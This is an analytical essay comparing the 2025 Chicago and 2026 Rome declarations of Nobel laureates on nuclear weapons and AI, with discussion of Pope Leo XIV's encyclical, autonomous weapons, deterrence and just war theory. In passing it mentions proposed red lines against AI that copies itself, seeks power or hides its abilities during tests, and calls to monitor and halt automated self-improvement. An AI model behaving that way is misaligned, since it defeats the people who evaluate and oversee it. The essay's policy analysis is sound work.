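The idea for an assembly of Nobel laureates grew out of the Lindau meetings, where laureates have gathered with young scientists since 1951. In 2024 the physicists David Gross and Brian Schmidt started the second Mainau Declaration against nuclear weapons. They then proposed the assembly, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* (2025) also credits Daniel Holz, a physicist at the University of Chicago. Holz runs the university's Existential Risk Laboratory and chairs the science and security board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock.

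Holz's laboratory and the Bulletin hosted the meeting with Pugwash and the Outrider Foundation. The website of the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War also shows the logo of Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation, but lists no funding amounts.

The website lists ten people on the organising committee, one of them as an observer. Three were laureates: Gross, Schmidt and Juan Manuel Santos. Two more came from organisations that have won the peace prize, Pugwash and Nihon Hidankyo. Most of the others were specialists in nuclear policy, such as Alexandra Bell, who heads the Bulletin, and Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford. Nobody on the committee worked mainly on AI or belonged to the clergy.

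The organisers described the laureates as a stand-in for "the world's collective conscience" and planned to seat experts on nuclear weapons beside them. This was a large role for people who had won their prizes for work on quarks, exploding stars or a peace agreement. The organisers invited both groups because the experts knew which requests made sense and the laureates' involvement gave newspapers a reason to report those requests.

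### Three days in Chicago

The organisers kept most of the meeting closed. Participants drafted the recommendations and held off-the-record panels on nuclear winter, AI in nuclear command, missile defence, testing, deterrence, weapons in space, how leaders decide in a crisis, and the lack of diplomacy among nuclear powers. Experts can concede a point more easily in private, especially if they have to work with a government afterwards. But outsiders cannot tell who wanted which clause, or what the participants considered and dropped.

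On 16 July, the 80th anniversary of the first nuclear test, the organisers opened the event to the public. The University of Chicago reports speeches by Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that prepares for the treaty banning all nuclear tests, and Cardinal Silvano Maria Tomasi, an adviser to Pope Leo on nuclear issues. Afterwards the Kronos Quartet gave a concert about times when nuclear war nearly started by accident.

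Published figures for the meeting differ because they count different things. About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts attended, according to an editor's note in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), which reprints the full text. The university counts 13 laureates and 40 experts in the group that issued the declaration on the last day. Physics Today reported that 129 laureates and 44 experts had signed by early September. Only about 20 laureates had been in Chicago, so more than 100 of the laureates who signed had not helped to negotiate the text.

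The number of recommendations in the Chicago declaration depends on how they are counted. The assembly's website gives 14, the university 13 and Pugwash nine. The list of actions has nine paragraphs, in which the words "call on" occur 14 times. Thirteen of those calls address states, which may be how the university reached its figure. The other asks scientists, academics, civil society and "communities of faith" to put pressure on leaders. So the Chicago signatories already wanted religious allies, but to create political will rather than to decide what to demand.

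### The move to the Vatican

The Chicago group started the second assembly with IPPNW, the physicians' organisation, according to IPPNW's announcement on the Peace and Health Blog. They chose the Vatican because the Church favours abolishing nuclear weapons and because Leo XIV had just called for limits on AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*. The co-sponsors Mares lists include the Bulletin, Holz's laboratory, Harvard Medical School and two Catholic universities, Notre Dame and the Catholic University of America. Co-sponsors may provide money, staff or only their names, and she does not specify which of them paid for what.

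The organisers held the Rome meeting on the same dates as the Chicago one, 14 to 16 July, and participants signed the declaration on the anniversary of the first nuclear test. Two weeks before the meeting, Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings had announced discussions with Pope Leo. Mares names five cardinals among the Vatican's speakers, but not the pope.

Each side gained standing from the other. Schmidt valued the pope's enormous audience. Andrea Ciucci, an official of the Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the Vatican on bioethics and technology, told Rome Reports in *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* that the text was particularly important because Nobel laureates had signed it. IPPNW had gained standing in a similar way from John Paul II's letter in 1981.

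### Who was in the room

The Chicago meeting had too few AI specialists, so the organisers of the Rome assembly brought in staff from the leading AI companies and from a smaller one called Aaru. Experts on nuclear policy in Asia, where several of the world's arsenals are growing, also took part. APLN (2026), a network of security specialists from Asia and the Pacific, names four of its members who participated, including Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear policy; Manpreet Sethi, who works at a defence research centre in New Delhi; and Tatsujiro Suzuki, who sat on a panel with Zhao about technology in the service of humanity.

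A member of the Russian Academy of Sciences also attended, which disarmament advocates welcomed because Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. The Soviet scientists at Pugwash had personal connections to their leaders, but Mares does not name the Russian participant or describe any such connection.

Most of the people who would have to carry out the declaration were not there. Mares, Clarke and Aleteia name no serving minister or military commander from a nuclear-armed state, and no chief executive of an AI company. An Anthropic researcher can explain to a cardinal how a model fails, but cannot promise that the company will slow down.

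*From the Nuclear Age to the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a commentary the news service IPS published just before the meeting, described the expected clergy as Catholic, which matches the names Mares gives. It also listed Soka Gakkai, a Buddhist movement that campaigns against nuclear weapons. IPS produced the article with Soka Gakkai's international body, so IPS had an interest in mentioning the movement.

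### How the Rome text took shape

Participants heard presentations on eight themes, according to *AI for peace*, the Bulletin's report from Rome (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin 2026). They also split into working groups. In one, on "A New Architecture of Global Responsibility", the political theorist Toni Erskine and others discussed international law, AI regulation and the prospects for talks between the United States, Russia and China, according to ANU. The groups contributed to the drafting, but ANU does not name the people who wrote the text.

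Some of the Rome declaration was written before the participants arrived. Clarke quotes a sentence from the organisers' preparatory materials about "embarking on an equally dangerous AI race", and the adopted declaration repeats it word for word. The ending came from the Chicago declaration, which also closes with the line from Russell's manifesto about remembering your humanity, followed by the same sentence about the survival of future generations. Two hundred people would struggle to write a page together in two days, so it was reasonable to prepare a draft, but it means the participants' influence lay mostly in what they added or struck out.

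The text of 16 July has no clause on autonomous weapons. IPS had reported on 13 July that the organisers intended the declaration to address them, along with nuclear weapons and "new digital protocols". On 15 July, with the meeting under way, the Austrian agency Kathpress' *Nobelpreisträger arbeiten an neuer Erklärung zu KI und Frieden* described autonomous weapons as central to the discussions. No public account of the drafting explains the omission. The participants may have disagreed, decided to leave the subject to the diplomats in Geneva, or simply wanted a shorter document.

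The declaration exists in two slightly different versions. The one on the Bulletin's website asks nuclear-armed states to "strengthen strategic stability". In nuclear policy, this phrase usually describes a balance in which neither side would gain by striking first, and it tends to imply that both sides keep their weapons. The version published by the Elders, Santos's group of former leaders, leaves the phrase out. The omission may be ordinary editing, since the Bulletin's copy also misspells the name of the encyclical, but a supporter of abolition would have had good reason to want the phrase removed.

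It is also unclear who endorsed the declaration. According to its heading, the participants adopted it, and Aleteia reports that more than 200 of them affirmed it. ANU's account suggests that the signing ceremony was only for laureates, and according to a caption in Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, more than a dozen signed that day. Mares counts more than two dozen laureates at the meetings. Aleteia's figure of 30 is higher because it includes organisations such as IPPNW.

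The AI companies' staff were part of a gathering that adopted the text, but that does not make them signatories. Being part of the gathering commits them to much less than signing a sentence about slowing down their employer would.

### The two texts side by side

| Subject | Chicago, July 2025 | Rome, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Nuclear-armed states should ensure "meaningful and enhanced" human control and oversight of nuclear command | No automated system should make the final decision to launch; a treaty should prohibit "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems |
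| Number of people deciding | At least two in any decision to use nuclear weapons | No request |
| Time to decide | More time to check information and to judge whether to use force | More time, lower alert levels and a move away from launching on warning |
| Interference with nuclear systems | No request on cyberattacks | Fail-safe reviews; no cyber operations against nuclear command |
| AI developers | No request | Publish the principles that guide their models and accept liability; no fully automated self-improvement without means to monitor and halt it; mechanisms for a coordinated slowdown |
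| Arms control | A US-Russian successor to the New START treaty, talks with China, a test ban in force, restraint on missile defence | New negotiations and a halt to arms racing, with no country named |
| Abolition | A long-term goal | Negotiations within an agreed period |
| Autonomous weapons | No request | No request |

The Chicago signatories included one paragraph on AI in a declaration about nuclear weapons. They asked Russia and the United States to begin negotiating a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and to stay within the treaty's limits in the meantime. New START expired in February 2026, and five months later laureates at Lindau were still asking for the negotiations to begin.

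Their two-person rule is almost as easy to check, and it would matter most in the United States, where the president alone decides. But the signatories asked that two people be "involved" in the decision, and an American official could reply that the defence secretary already joins the president's emergency conference. The rule would be sure to change the American system only if it required the second person's consent, not just their presence.

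In Rome the participants dropped the two-person rule, the test ban, missile defence and every country's name. The Chicago wording on missile defence had named China, Russia and the United States. Leaving countries out makes a text easier for a mixed group to adopt, particularly when one participant belongs to the Russian Academy of Sciences and others work for American companies, but it also means that no individual government has to respond.

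The Rome declaration was vaguer than Chicago's on some points, but it was more specific about decision time. The Chicago signatories wanted leaders to have more time, and the Rome participants named launch on warning as the policy that takes it away. A president who is prepared to wait for the first impact can ask to see the raw radar data, or have somebody check whether two warnings came from the same faulty model. Abandoning launch on warning might therefore do more for human control than any rule about software.

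The fail-safe reviews are also fairly concrete. In each, a state checks its own nuclear forces for ways an accident, an intruder or a faulty system could set them off. The Rome participants wanted the reviews to look for AI that might take control of or manipulate those forces. A government could do this alone, without waiting for its rivals or revealing its secrets, so outsiders would have trouble finding out how thorough the review had been.

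### What the AI specialists' subjects added

The largest additions concern AI companies, which the Chicago signatories had not addressed. The Rome participants wanted developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to be liable when the models depart from them. They required that AI serve humanity's interests, including international law and human rights, but otherwise left the content of the principles open, so a developer that published modest principles would have little to be liable for.

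The next request concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which do the same in turn. Many researchers worry that this process could outpace anyone's ability to understand it. The participants wrote that no organisation should start it, and no government should allow it, "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". The request covers only "fully-automated" improvement.

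Those two qualifications allow a lot. If a company has its models design experiments, write the code and choose the next design, while one engineer approves each new version, the process is not fully automated. But the engineer, like the president who works from a machine's summary, could have authority but little information. If nobody approves anything but the company can shut down the computers, it has a means of halting the system, though it might not notice in time that it should.

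The participants called on governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", frontier meaning the most capable systems. They suggested doing this through verification and through evaluations inside and outside the companies. A company will not slow down alone if it fears its competitors, so it needs a way to check that they have slowed down too. Headlines about the slowdown went further than the participants, who asked for the means to coordinate one but set no date for using them and no level of capability that should trigger their use.

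Widening the coalition also brought in subjects less closely connected to nuclear war. The preamble warns of mass job losses, and other passages cover media literacy, young people's education and a "digital commons" of shared data. Some of these subjects may help keep a broad group together. They also give diplomats who want to avoid the nuclear clauses many other points to support.

### Who decides what is reckless?

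Most newspapers reported the treaty proposal, whose meaning depends on the word "reckless". The participants did not define the word or say who would apply it. They said the prohibition was meant to preserve meaningful human control, so one could read "reckless" as covering any use of AI that removes such control, but the term "meaningful human control" is just as unsettled.

Software that fires missiles by itself is reckless under any interpretation, and the participants had already ruled it out in the preceding sentence. Software that predicts when a submarine's pump will fail is probably harmless. Uses between these two are harder to judge. A model that sorts satellite data might detect a real launch sooner and give the president another minute to think. But if the same model also processes radar data, the satellite and radar warnings are no longer independent. Whether a state has been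 reckless then depends on details of its warning system that it will never publish.

In practice each government would judge its own systems, at least until a treaty appointed another judge. No government describes its own nuclear programme as reckless. American, Russian and Chinese commanders could all say that they had integrated AI carefully, and could support the proposed treaty without changing their systems.

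The loose wording can still be defended. A complete ban would have covered uses that could make false alarms less likely, so the nuclear specialists in the room had reason to resist one. Engineers and lawyers need months, not two days, to write a precise list of permitted and forbidden uses. If Jeffrey Knopf is right about the Cold War, campaigners have also had more influence over whether governments negotiate than over what they agree. If so, a coalition needs only a demand clear enough to start the talks, and can leave the definitions to negotiators.

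I find this persuasive for the treaty as a goal but not as a reason to omit every test.

### How the demand changed in the press

Reporters changed the sentence's meaning when they shortened it. Mares opens her article by describing a declaration that urges a treaty banning AI "from nuclear launch systems". Later she describes a treaty ensuring that no automated system makes the final decision to launch. The participants did want to rule out automated launch, but they said so in a separate sentence, and their proposed treaty would prohibit only reckless integration.

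According to *AI for peace* (2026), a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP, the participants called for a binding treaty against "fully automated launch mechanisms". It cites the Bulletin's report as its source. It also says the signatories warned that algorithms cut decision times from minutes to seconds, but that figure is not in the declaration.

These two versions err in opposite directions. Mares's ban might cover software that ranks a president's possible responses to an attack, if advice to the president counts as part of a launch system. UDLAP's version would not cover it, since a human still gives the order. Under the adopted text, coverage depends on whether somebody considers the software reckless. A reader who supports "the Rome Declaration" after seeing only a news report could be supporting any of the three versions.

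Other reports still mentioned autonomous weapons, which the drafters had dropped. Independent Catholic News' *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*, which carries a Vatican Media report, gives the declaration a long title that includes "Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons". CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026) says the signatories called for cooperation on autonomous weapons. The long title closely matches the plans that IPS described three days before the signing, so these reporters probably relied on an announcement rather than the finished text.

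IPPNW's announcement also changes the emphasis, presenting the declaration as a call to abolish nuclear weapons without mentioning the proposed AI treaty. Ruth Mitchell believes the integration of AI is irreversible and concludes that nuclear weapons must be abolished. If she is right, a treaty against reckless integration comes too late. The declaration contains both demands, a few paragraphs apart, so people who disagree about which one is realistic could still adopt it.

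Clarke and APLN quoted the words "reckless integration" exactly, so even short news reports could be accurate. The problem also occurred in coverage of the Chicago assembly. The University of Chicago reported that the 2025 assembly had called for satellites and AI to help detect nuclear tests. The Chicago declaration contains no such request, though someone may well have made it in a speech.

### Collecting signatures without a meeting

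The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines collected signatures for a finished statement instead of holding an assembly, which is more expensive. They released the statement during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports more than 200 signatories, including 10 Nobel laureates. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, and to have "robust enforcement mechanisms" working by then.

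The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former presidents Santos and Mary Robinson, and the actor Stephen Fry. Transformer lists no religious leader among them. The AI industry is better represented than in the Rome declaration, because company staff signed as individuals. They included Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Ian Goodfellow, a senior scientist at Google DeepMind, but not the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

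It also reached senior Chinese scientists, including Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, and Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Participants did not need a visa or have to sit on a panel with a rival.

The 2025 signatories did not specify the red lines. A 2024 statement had proposed red lines against AI that copies itself without permission, seeks power, carries out cyberattacks on its own or hides its abilities during tests. Many people signed both statements. Perhaps the organisers in 2025 thought that fewer people would sign a list of prohibitions. The Rome participants made the same trade-off over the word "reckless", but they met in person and could have objected, unlike the 2025 signatories.

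The Statement on Superintelligence was shorter and more definite. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published it in October 2025. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. They included the friar Paolo Benanti, Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

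Rice and Bannon probably could not have drafted six principles together at Castel Gandolfo, but they can both sign a short statement because neither has to accept the other's reasons for signing. The range of signatories is useful evidence that concern about AI crosses party lines, but a negotiator can learn much less from it about what any of them would accept in exchange for something else.

Assemblies and signature lists differ less than they seem to, since an assembly's declaration continues to collect signatures after the participants go home. The Chicago declaration went from 13 laureate signatories to 129 in under two months. The Rome organisers later invited the public to sign through the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons*.

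### After the signing

The Chicago declaration soon stopped gaining laureate signatories. Physics Today counted 129 in September 2025, and Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings gave the same number in July 2026. By then the organisers were looking for a different audience. Gross, Schmidt and the chemistry laureate W. E. Moerner presented the recommendations to 600 young scientists at Lindau and asked them to tell their friends, families and colleagues about them.

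Gross told them that the half-life of civilisation was 34 years. He based this on his estimate that the chance of nuclear war is about two per cent a year. If that chance stays the same, the probability of having avoided a war is multiplied by 0.98 each year and falls to one half after about 34 years. The arithmetic is correct, but the two per cent is Gross's own judgement. At one per cent, his figure for the end of the twentieth century, the half-life would be about 69 years.

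The Rome participants created no office to follow up on the declaration, and the text sets no date for another meeting. Before the assembly, IPS had asked whether the event would begin a continuing "Rome Process". According to Clarke, Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, wrote on 27 July that the declaration's practical value would depend on governments turning it into rules.

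Two days later, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published an appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they might be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting its pace. This request resembles the slowdown clause from Rome, and it came from people much more closely involved in developing AI. But 13 days is very little time to organise 1,300 signatures, and Clarke reports that the appeal came after the assembly without saying that one led to the other.

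The next large gathering was the twentieth world summit of Nobel peace laureates, held in Rome from 2 to 4 December 2026. Laureates have held these summits since 1999, and the organisers chose "AI Journey for Peace" as the theme for this one. More than 20 Nobel winners came, according to EWTN News' *Nobel laureates meet Pope Leo XIV to discuss AI's impact* (2026). When Leo XIV received them on the first day, he encouraged them to keep looking for "an unarmed and disarming peace", a phrase the July participants had used as their subtitle, but he did not mention the July declaration.

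The peace laureates' final text was blunter than the July text. The laureates asked for a binding treaty, which by Zazoom's summary would regulate AI in general, and for a ban on autonomous weapons, a subject that had been dropped at Castel Gandolfo. They made both requests less than four weeks before the Red Lines signatories' deadline for having enforceable limits in place.

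## The moral arguments religious leaders bring

About seven weeks before the Rome declaration, Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical that its organisers took as their inspiration. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), and presented it at the Vatican on 25 May. Much of it concerns ordinary life with AI, including work, education and disinformation. The passages on weapons are in the last chapter. Leo addressed the letter to everyone, so at least some of his reasons need to persuade people who do not accept a pope's authority.

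### From moral judgement to human control

In paragraph 197, Leo worries that autonomous weapons make war easier to start. A government that can send machines risks fewer of its own soldiers, so it may use force before trying every alternative.

In paragraph 198 Leo writes, "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable," and argues that moral judgement is more than calculation. Suppose targeting software calculates a 90 per cent chance that a man on a roof is directing artillery, and predicts that a missile strike would kill two other people in the house. Even if both figures are right, somebody still has to decide whether to kill three people based on them, and in Leo's view that decision is not just another calculation. He concludes that nobody may hand a lethal or irreversible decision to a machine. For nuclear weapons "irreversible" matters as much as "lethal", since no one can recall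 a ballistic missile after launch.

Paragraph 199 contains three criteria: responsibility, time for judgement and the protection of civilians. Leo says that whoever selects targets must not confuse fighters with bystanders. National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* quotes his objection to any technology that lets people attack "without seeing the face of human beings". For more than a century, artillery crews have fired at people they could not see, so this objection is not specific to AI. The time criterion is more useful to nuclear campaigners because it supports their demand that states stop planning to launch on warning.

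Three requirements follow in paragraph 200. People must be able to trace each decision to the humans who made it, so that nobody can blame the machine. Humans must control lethal force. And states need a shared framework to curb the arms race and protect civilians.

Leo asks for both traceability and control, and it is possible to have one without the other. An air force could record every step by which a drone chose its target, and name the officer who launched it, even though no human had decided on that particular death. Or an officer could approve every strike while nobody could reconstruct why the software had proposed it.

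Leo's wording on control is stricter than a ban on automated launch. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) highlights his refusal to leave the choice to kill to "opaque or automated processes". A president who picks from a model's ranked list has not automated the choice, but the process behind the list is opaque, so by Leo's standard the president may already have delegated part of the decision.

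The largest AI models are all somewhat opaque, even to the people who build them, so a strict reading of the sentence would keep nearly every modern model away from a nuclear decision. A looser reading would exclude only models whose output the user cannot check. Leo does not choose between these readings, and much of the practical argument about AI in early warning is about which one to adopt.

### What "disarming" AI means

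Leo's most quoted phrase, that AI must be "disarmed", is mostly about competition rather than weapons. In paragraph 110 he defines it as freeing AI from "the mentality of 'armed' competition", which he says is economic and cognitive as well as military. He has in mind the race for more powerful algorithms and bigger datasets, and the assumption that whoever has the technical power also has the right to govern. He is not asking anyone to give up the technology. At the presentation he called the word strong and said he had chosen it deliberately, comparing the task with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament.

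Cusimano Love (2026) stresses in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* that regulation alone would not satisfy Pope Leo. She is a political scientist who advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations, so she is well informed about the text but not neutral. She also quotes his remark that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine its morality. The Rome participants asked companies to publish the principles that guide their models, but a company could do that and still have written every principle itself, which is what Leo objects to.

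The comparison with nuclear disarmament is limited. Inspectors can count warheads and watch workers cut up a missile, but AI has no equivalent unit, and the same kind of model can sort satellite images or read X-rays. "Disarm AI" therefore describes an attitude that Leo wants developers and governments to adopt, not a rule that anyone could verify. The three requirements of paragraph 200 would give negotiators much more to work with.

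### Which premises need religious belief

Leo inherited his account of the human mind from earlier Vatican work, above all *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from the Church's departments for doctrine and for culture. The note grants that machines "think", but only in the sense of calculating. It holds that human beings are a unity of body and soul and decide their destiny in the heart, where God meets them. It adds that even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent would only be performing functions.

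An atheist who believes that brains are physical systems has no reason to accept that last claim. If neurons can produce moral judgement, perhaps circuits can too. Such a reader may well agree that today's machines lack it, but that argument against delegating holds only until machines acquire it, whereas Leo's is permanent. Governments that banned autonomous killing by treaty because machines judge badly would have to reconsider the ban whenever the machines improved, which at present happens every few months.

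The argument from responsibility is easier for a secular reader to accept. *Antiqua et nova* says that only a human person can be morally responsible, and it quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy to shift responsibility from man to machine. Readers who set aside the question of worthiness can still see the problem, because a court cannot imprison software, and a widow who wants to know why her husband died will get no apology from it. But legislators could make the officer who launches an autonomous weapon responsible for everything it does, much as a dog's owner is responsible for the dog. The argument therefore supports tracing decisions to humans better than it supports requiring a human to decide on every strike.

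The argument from dignity does cover every strike. In paragraph 183 Leo warns of a culture that turns the enemy into a statistic. The argument is that if a program sorts a man into a category and kills him, he suffers a wrong beyond his death, because nobody considered him as a human being or could have spared him. Catholics trace this dignity to God's creation of each person. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made a very similar argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013 without using theology.

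Sceptics answer that a soldier under an artillery barrage gets no individual consideration either. That is true, and it somewhat weakens the argument from dignity. The best reply is probably that a gunner can stop firing when a white flag goes up, or when she learns that the target is a school. On this version of the argument, dignity requires that somebody be able to show mercy, even if nobody considers each victim individually.

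Other parts of the argument don't depend on religious belief. The Geneva Conventions already protect civilians, and the UN Charter already restricts war to self-defence and action that the Security Council authorises. Religious belief matters more for motivating people. In June, Leo told his cardinals that war is "never blessed by God" (Peterson, 2026, *Pope Leo tells cardinals war is ‘never blessed by God’*). This gave believers a reason to oppose war that atheists in the same coalition cannot use, though they can respect it.

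### Would a machine kill fewer civilians?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion or a desire for revenge. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until a target is confirmed, even if the enemy destroys it first. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each intended shot against the laws of war and the mission's orders and blocks any that would break them.

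His argument requires only that the machine behave better than people, which he considers a low standard. He cited a 2006 US Army survey from Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. If he is right, a rule that insists on human decisions would increase the number of victims, even though it is meant to protect their dignity.

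One reply is that the laws of war cannot be turned into a checklist. Commanders must weigh expected civilian deaths against the military advantage they hope for, and the two have no common unit. Programmers would have to decide in advance, for example, how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a bridge. But officers have no exact answer either, and today's models handle vague instructions far better than anything Arkin had when he wrote. Because this reply depends on machines handling such judgments badly, it gets weaker every year.

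Leo's point about the threshold for using force is a better argument. If machines halve the civilian deaths in each operation, but governments launch three times as many operations because they no longer fear for their own troops, total civilian deaths rise by half.

Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, disputes the assumption that a lower threshold is bad. In an interview with the Norwegian Catholic site katolsk.no (2026), he points to the Rwandan genocide, in which by his figure a million people died while no country would risk its own personnel to stop it. He says the threshold there was too high and asks what would have happened if somebody had sent autonomous weapons. He is right that the effect depends on which operations become easier. Neither he nor Leo has evidence about how often governments would use such weapons to stop a massacre or to start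 a war they would otherwise have avoided.

If a machine reliably spared more civilians in a war that would happen anyway, Leo's rule would lead to more deaths. His defenders would have to say that some methods are wrong even when they save lives, as many people say about torture. But armies could prevent some of those deaths while keeping the rule. Reichberg notes that software can identify non-combatants to protect them just as it can identify combatants to attack them. Armies could let a machine block a shot but not order one, so that soldiers would still decide whether to kill and Arkin's governor would still restrain the frightened ones.

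### Weapons that must act in seconds

If a ship's radar first picks up a missile 20 kilometres away, flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in a little over a minute. At three times that speed, it arrives in about 22 seconds. A crew might manage to approve one interception in that time, but not a dozen at once.

Leo seems to allow for this, granting in paragraph 183 that AI can improve the defence and protection of civilians. The Religion News Service column *AI will make war worse, Pope Leo warns* suggests he may have been thinking of the Ukrainian drones that knock down Russian drones on their way to cities. Reichberg counts air defence among the good uses of military AI, and he thinks "control" need not mean constant human intervention. An officer could set an area, a period and a type of target beforehand, then let the system fire by itself within those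 limits.

One could also argue that Leo's rule is about lethal force, so it doesn't apply to shooting down a missile, which has nobody on board. That argument holds only if the system has correctly identified the missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

Attack drones are a harder problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* describes Ukraine's use of AI in autonomous weapons as legitimate defence that few would deny to a country fighting for survival. Leo also accepts self-defence, but his requirements concern how a country fights, even when it has the right to fight. If Russian jamming cuts a Ukrainian drone's radio link and the drone then selects a vehicle to attack on its own, it may serve a just cause and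 still break the rule on control.

Ukrainians could fairly object that a rule requiring a radio link favours the side with the better jammer. Leo's only remedy is an international framework, which would help Ukraine if Russia also observed it.

The argument that machines should decide because they are faster is much weaker for nuclear retaliation than for defending a ship, which has to react within seconds or be hit. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait, confirm what happened and retaliate later, so it gains little by letting a machine decide faster.

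### Whether deterrence has kept the peace

Supporters of nuclear deterrence point out that the major powers fought two world wars in thirty years but have not fought a full-scale war with each other since 1945. They believe that leaders held back because each side could destroy the other, and that a world without nuclear weapons might be more violent. On this view, the popes are asking governments to give up the weapons that have prevented another such war.

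Leo's answer in paragraph 194 is narrower than his supporters sometimes suggest. He rejects as erroneous the belief that deterrence is "an indispensable prerequisite for security". One can agree with him and still think deterrence prevented a war in, say, 1962. Cusimano Love finds no difference between his criticism and that of Pope Francis, who held that even possessing nuclear weapons is immoral. She also applies to deterrence Leo's phrase about "a relational poverty" that always harms civilians. In paragraph 192, though, Leo uses the phrase to describe the use of force, violence and weapons, which a government that deters successfully would say it has avoided.

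Eighty years without a nuclear war do not show whether deterrence is safe or dangerous, however. If David Gross's estimate of a two per cent annual chance of nuclear war had held in every year since 1945, the chance of avoiding one for the first eighty years would have been about 20 per cent. At one per cent a year, it would have been about 45 per cent. Such a record is what one would expect if deterrence were safe, but it would not be very surprising if deterrence were dangerous.

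Catholic critics also object to deterrence on grounds that do not depend on the odds. Deterrence requires a sincere threat to kill huge numbers of civilians, and they think it is wrong to intend this even if the threat is never carried out. The American bishops conditionally accepted deterrence in 1983, but Cusimano Love considers their letter outdated and notes that it ranks well below an encyclical. That ranking settles which text carries more weight for Catholics, but not what a government should do if it disarms and its rival does not. Leo's reply, as Cusimano Love presents it, is that the time is always right to negotiate. She contrasts this with the Trump administration's view that talks must wait for better conditions.

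The coalitions can agree on human control over AI in nuclear command even if their members disagree completely about the weapons. A general who relies on deterrence wants the other side's launch decisions to be slow, deliberate and human, because a deterrent cannot restrain a faulty program. A bishop who wants to abolish the weapons has reason to ask for the same thing until they are gone.

### The quarrel over "just war"

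One sentence in paragraph 192 drew far more attention than the requirements for military AI. In it, Leo called "just war" theory outdated and complained that people had too often used it to defend wars of every sort, but he made an exception for "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense".

Just war theory goes back to Augustine in the fifth century, and Thomas Aquinas organized it in the thirteenth. One part covers the decision to go to war, which requires a just cause, a legitimate authority and a real prospect of success. Force must also be the last resort and must not do more harm than it prevents. Another part covers conduct in war, above all the duty not to attack non-combatants. Leo's remark surprised people partly because he belongs to the Augustinian order and used to lead it.

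He was writing during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. *What Pope Leo thinks about 'just war' theory* (USCCB, 2026), from the US bishops' conference, notes that the Trump administration had used the theory to justify the conflict. In *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?* (2026), Winright, a moral theologian in Ireland, counts more than 100 articles and interviews from those months that applied the theory, some to condemn the war and some to defend it. Winright says that Vice President JD Vance invoked the theory without attending to its principles.

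Some journalists reported that the pope had repudiated the doctrine, but most of the theologians who replied thought this overstated his position. Reichberg believes that Leo rejected only the "war of choice", in which a state uses force to right a perceived wrong. Governments widely accepted such wars in the nineteenth century, but Pius XII called the idea out of date in 1944, and John XXIII repeated the point in 1963. Reichberg recalls telling an audience that Ukraine was fighting a just war. An archbishop who agreed with him about Ukraine objected to the word "war": "That's not war, that's defense."

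Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican department for human development, seems to use the word as the archbishop did. He told EWTN News that the encyclical upholds self-defence, but that it remains "impossible to justify a war".

Winright's evidence comes from the encyclical, where Leo tells armies not to confuse combatants with non-combatants, calls force a last resort and asks for proportion in answering aggression, all of which are principles of just war theory. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* reports that the philosopher Edward Feser reads the text the same way. Leo applied the criteria himself soon afterwards, saying on his way to Madrid on 6 June that in Iran "the criteria for a just war are not present", according to Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* (2026). That weekend he also told journalists that the theory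 came from centuries when nobody could imagine modern weapons. The two remarks are consistent if he thinks the criteria can still rule out a war but can hardly ever justify one.

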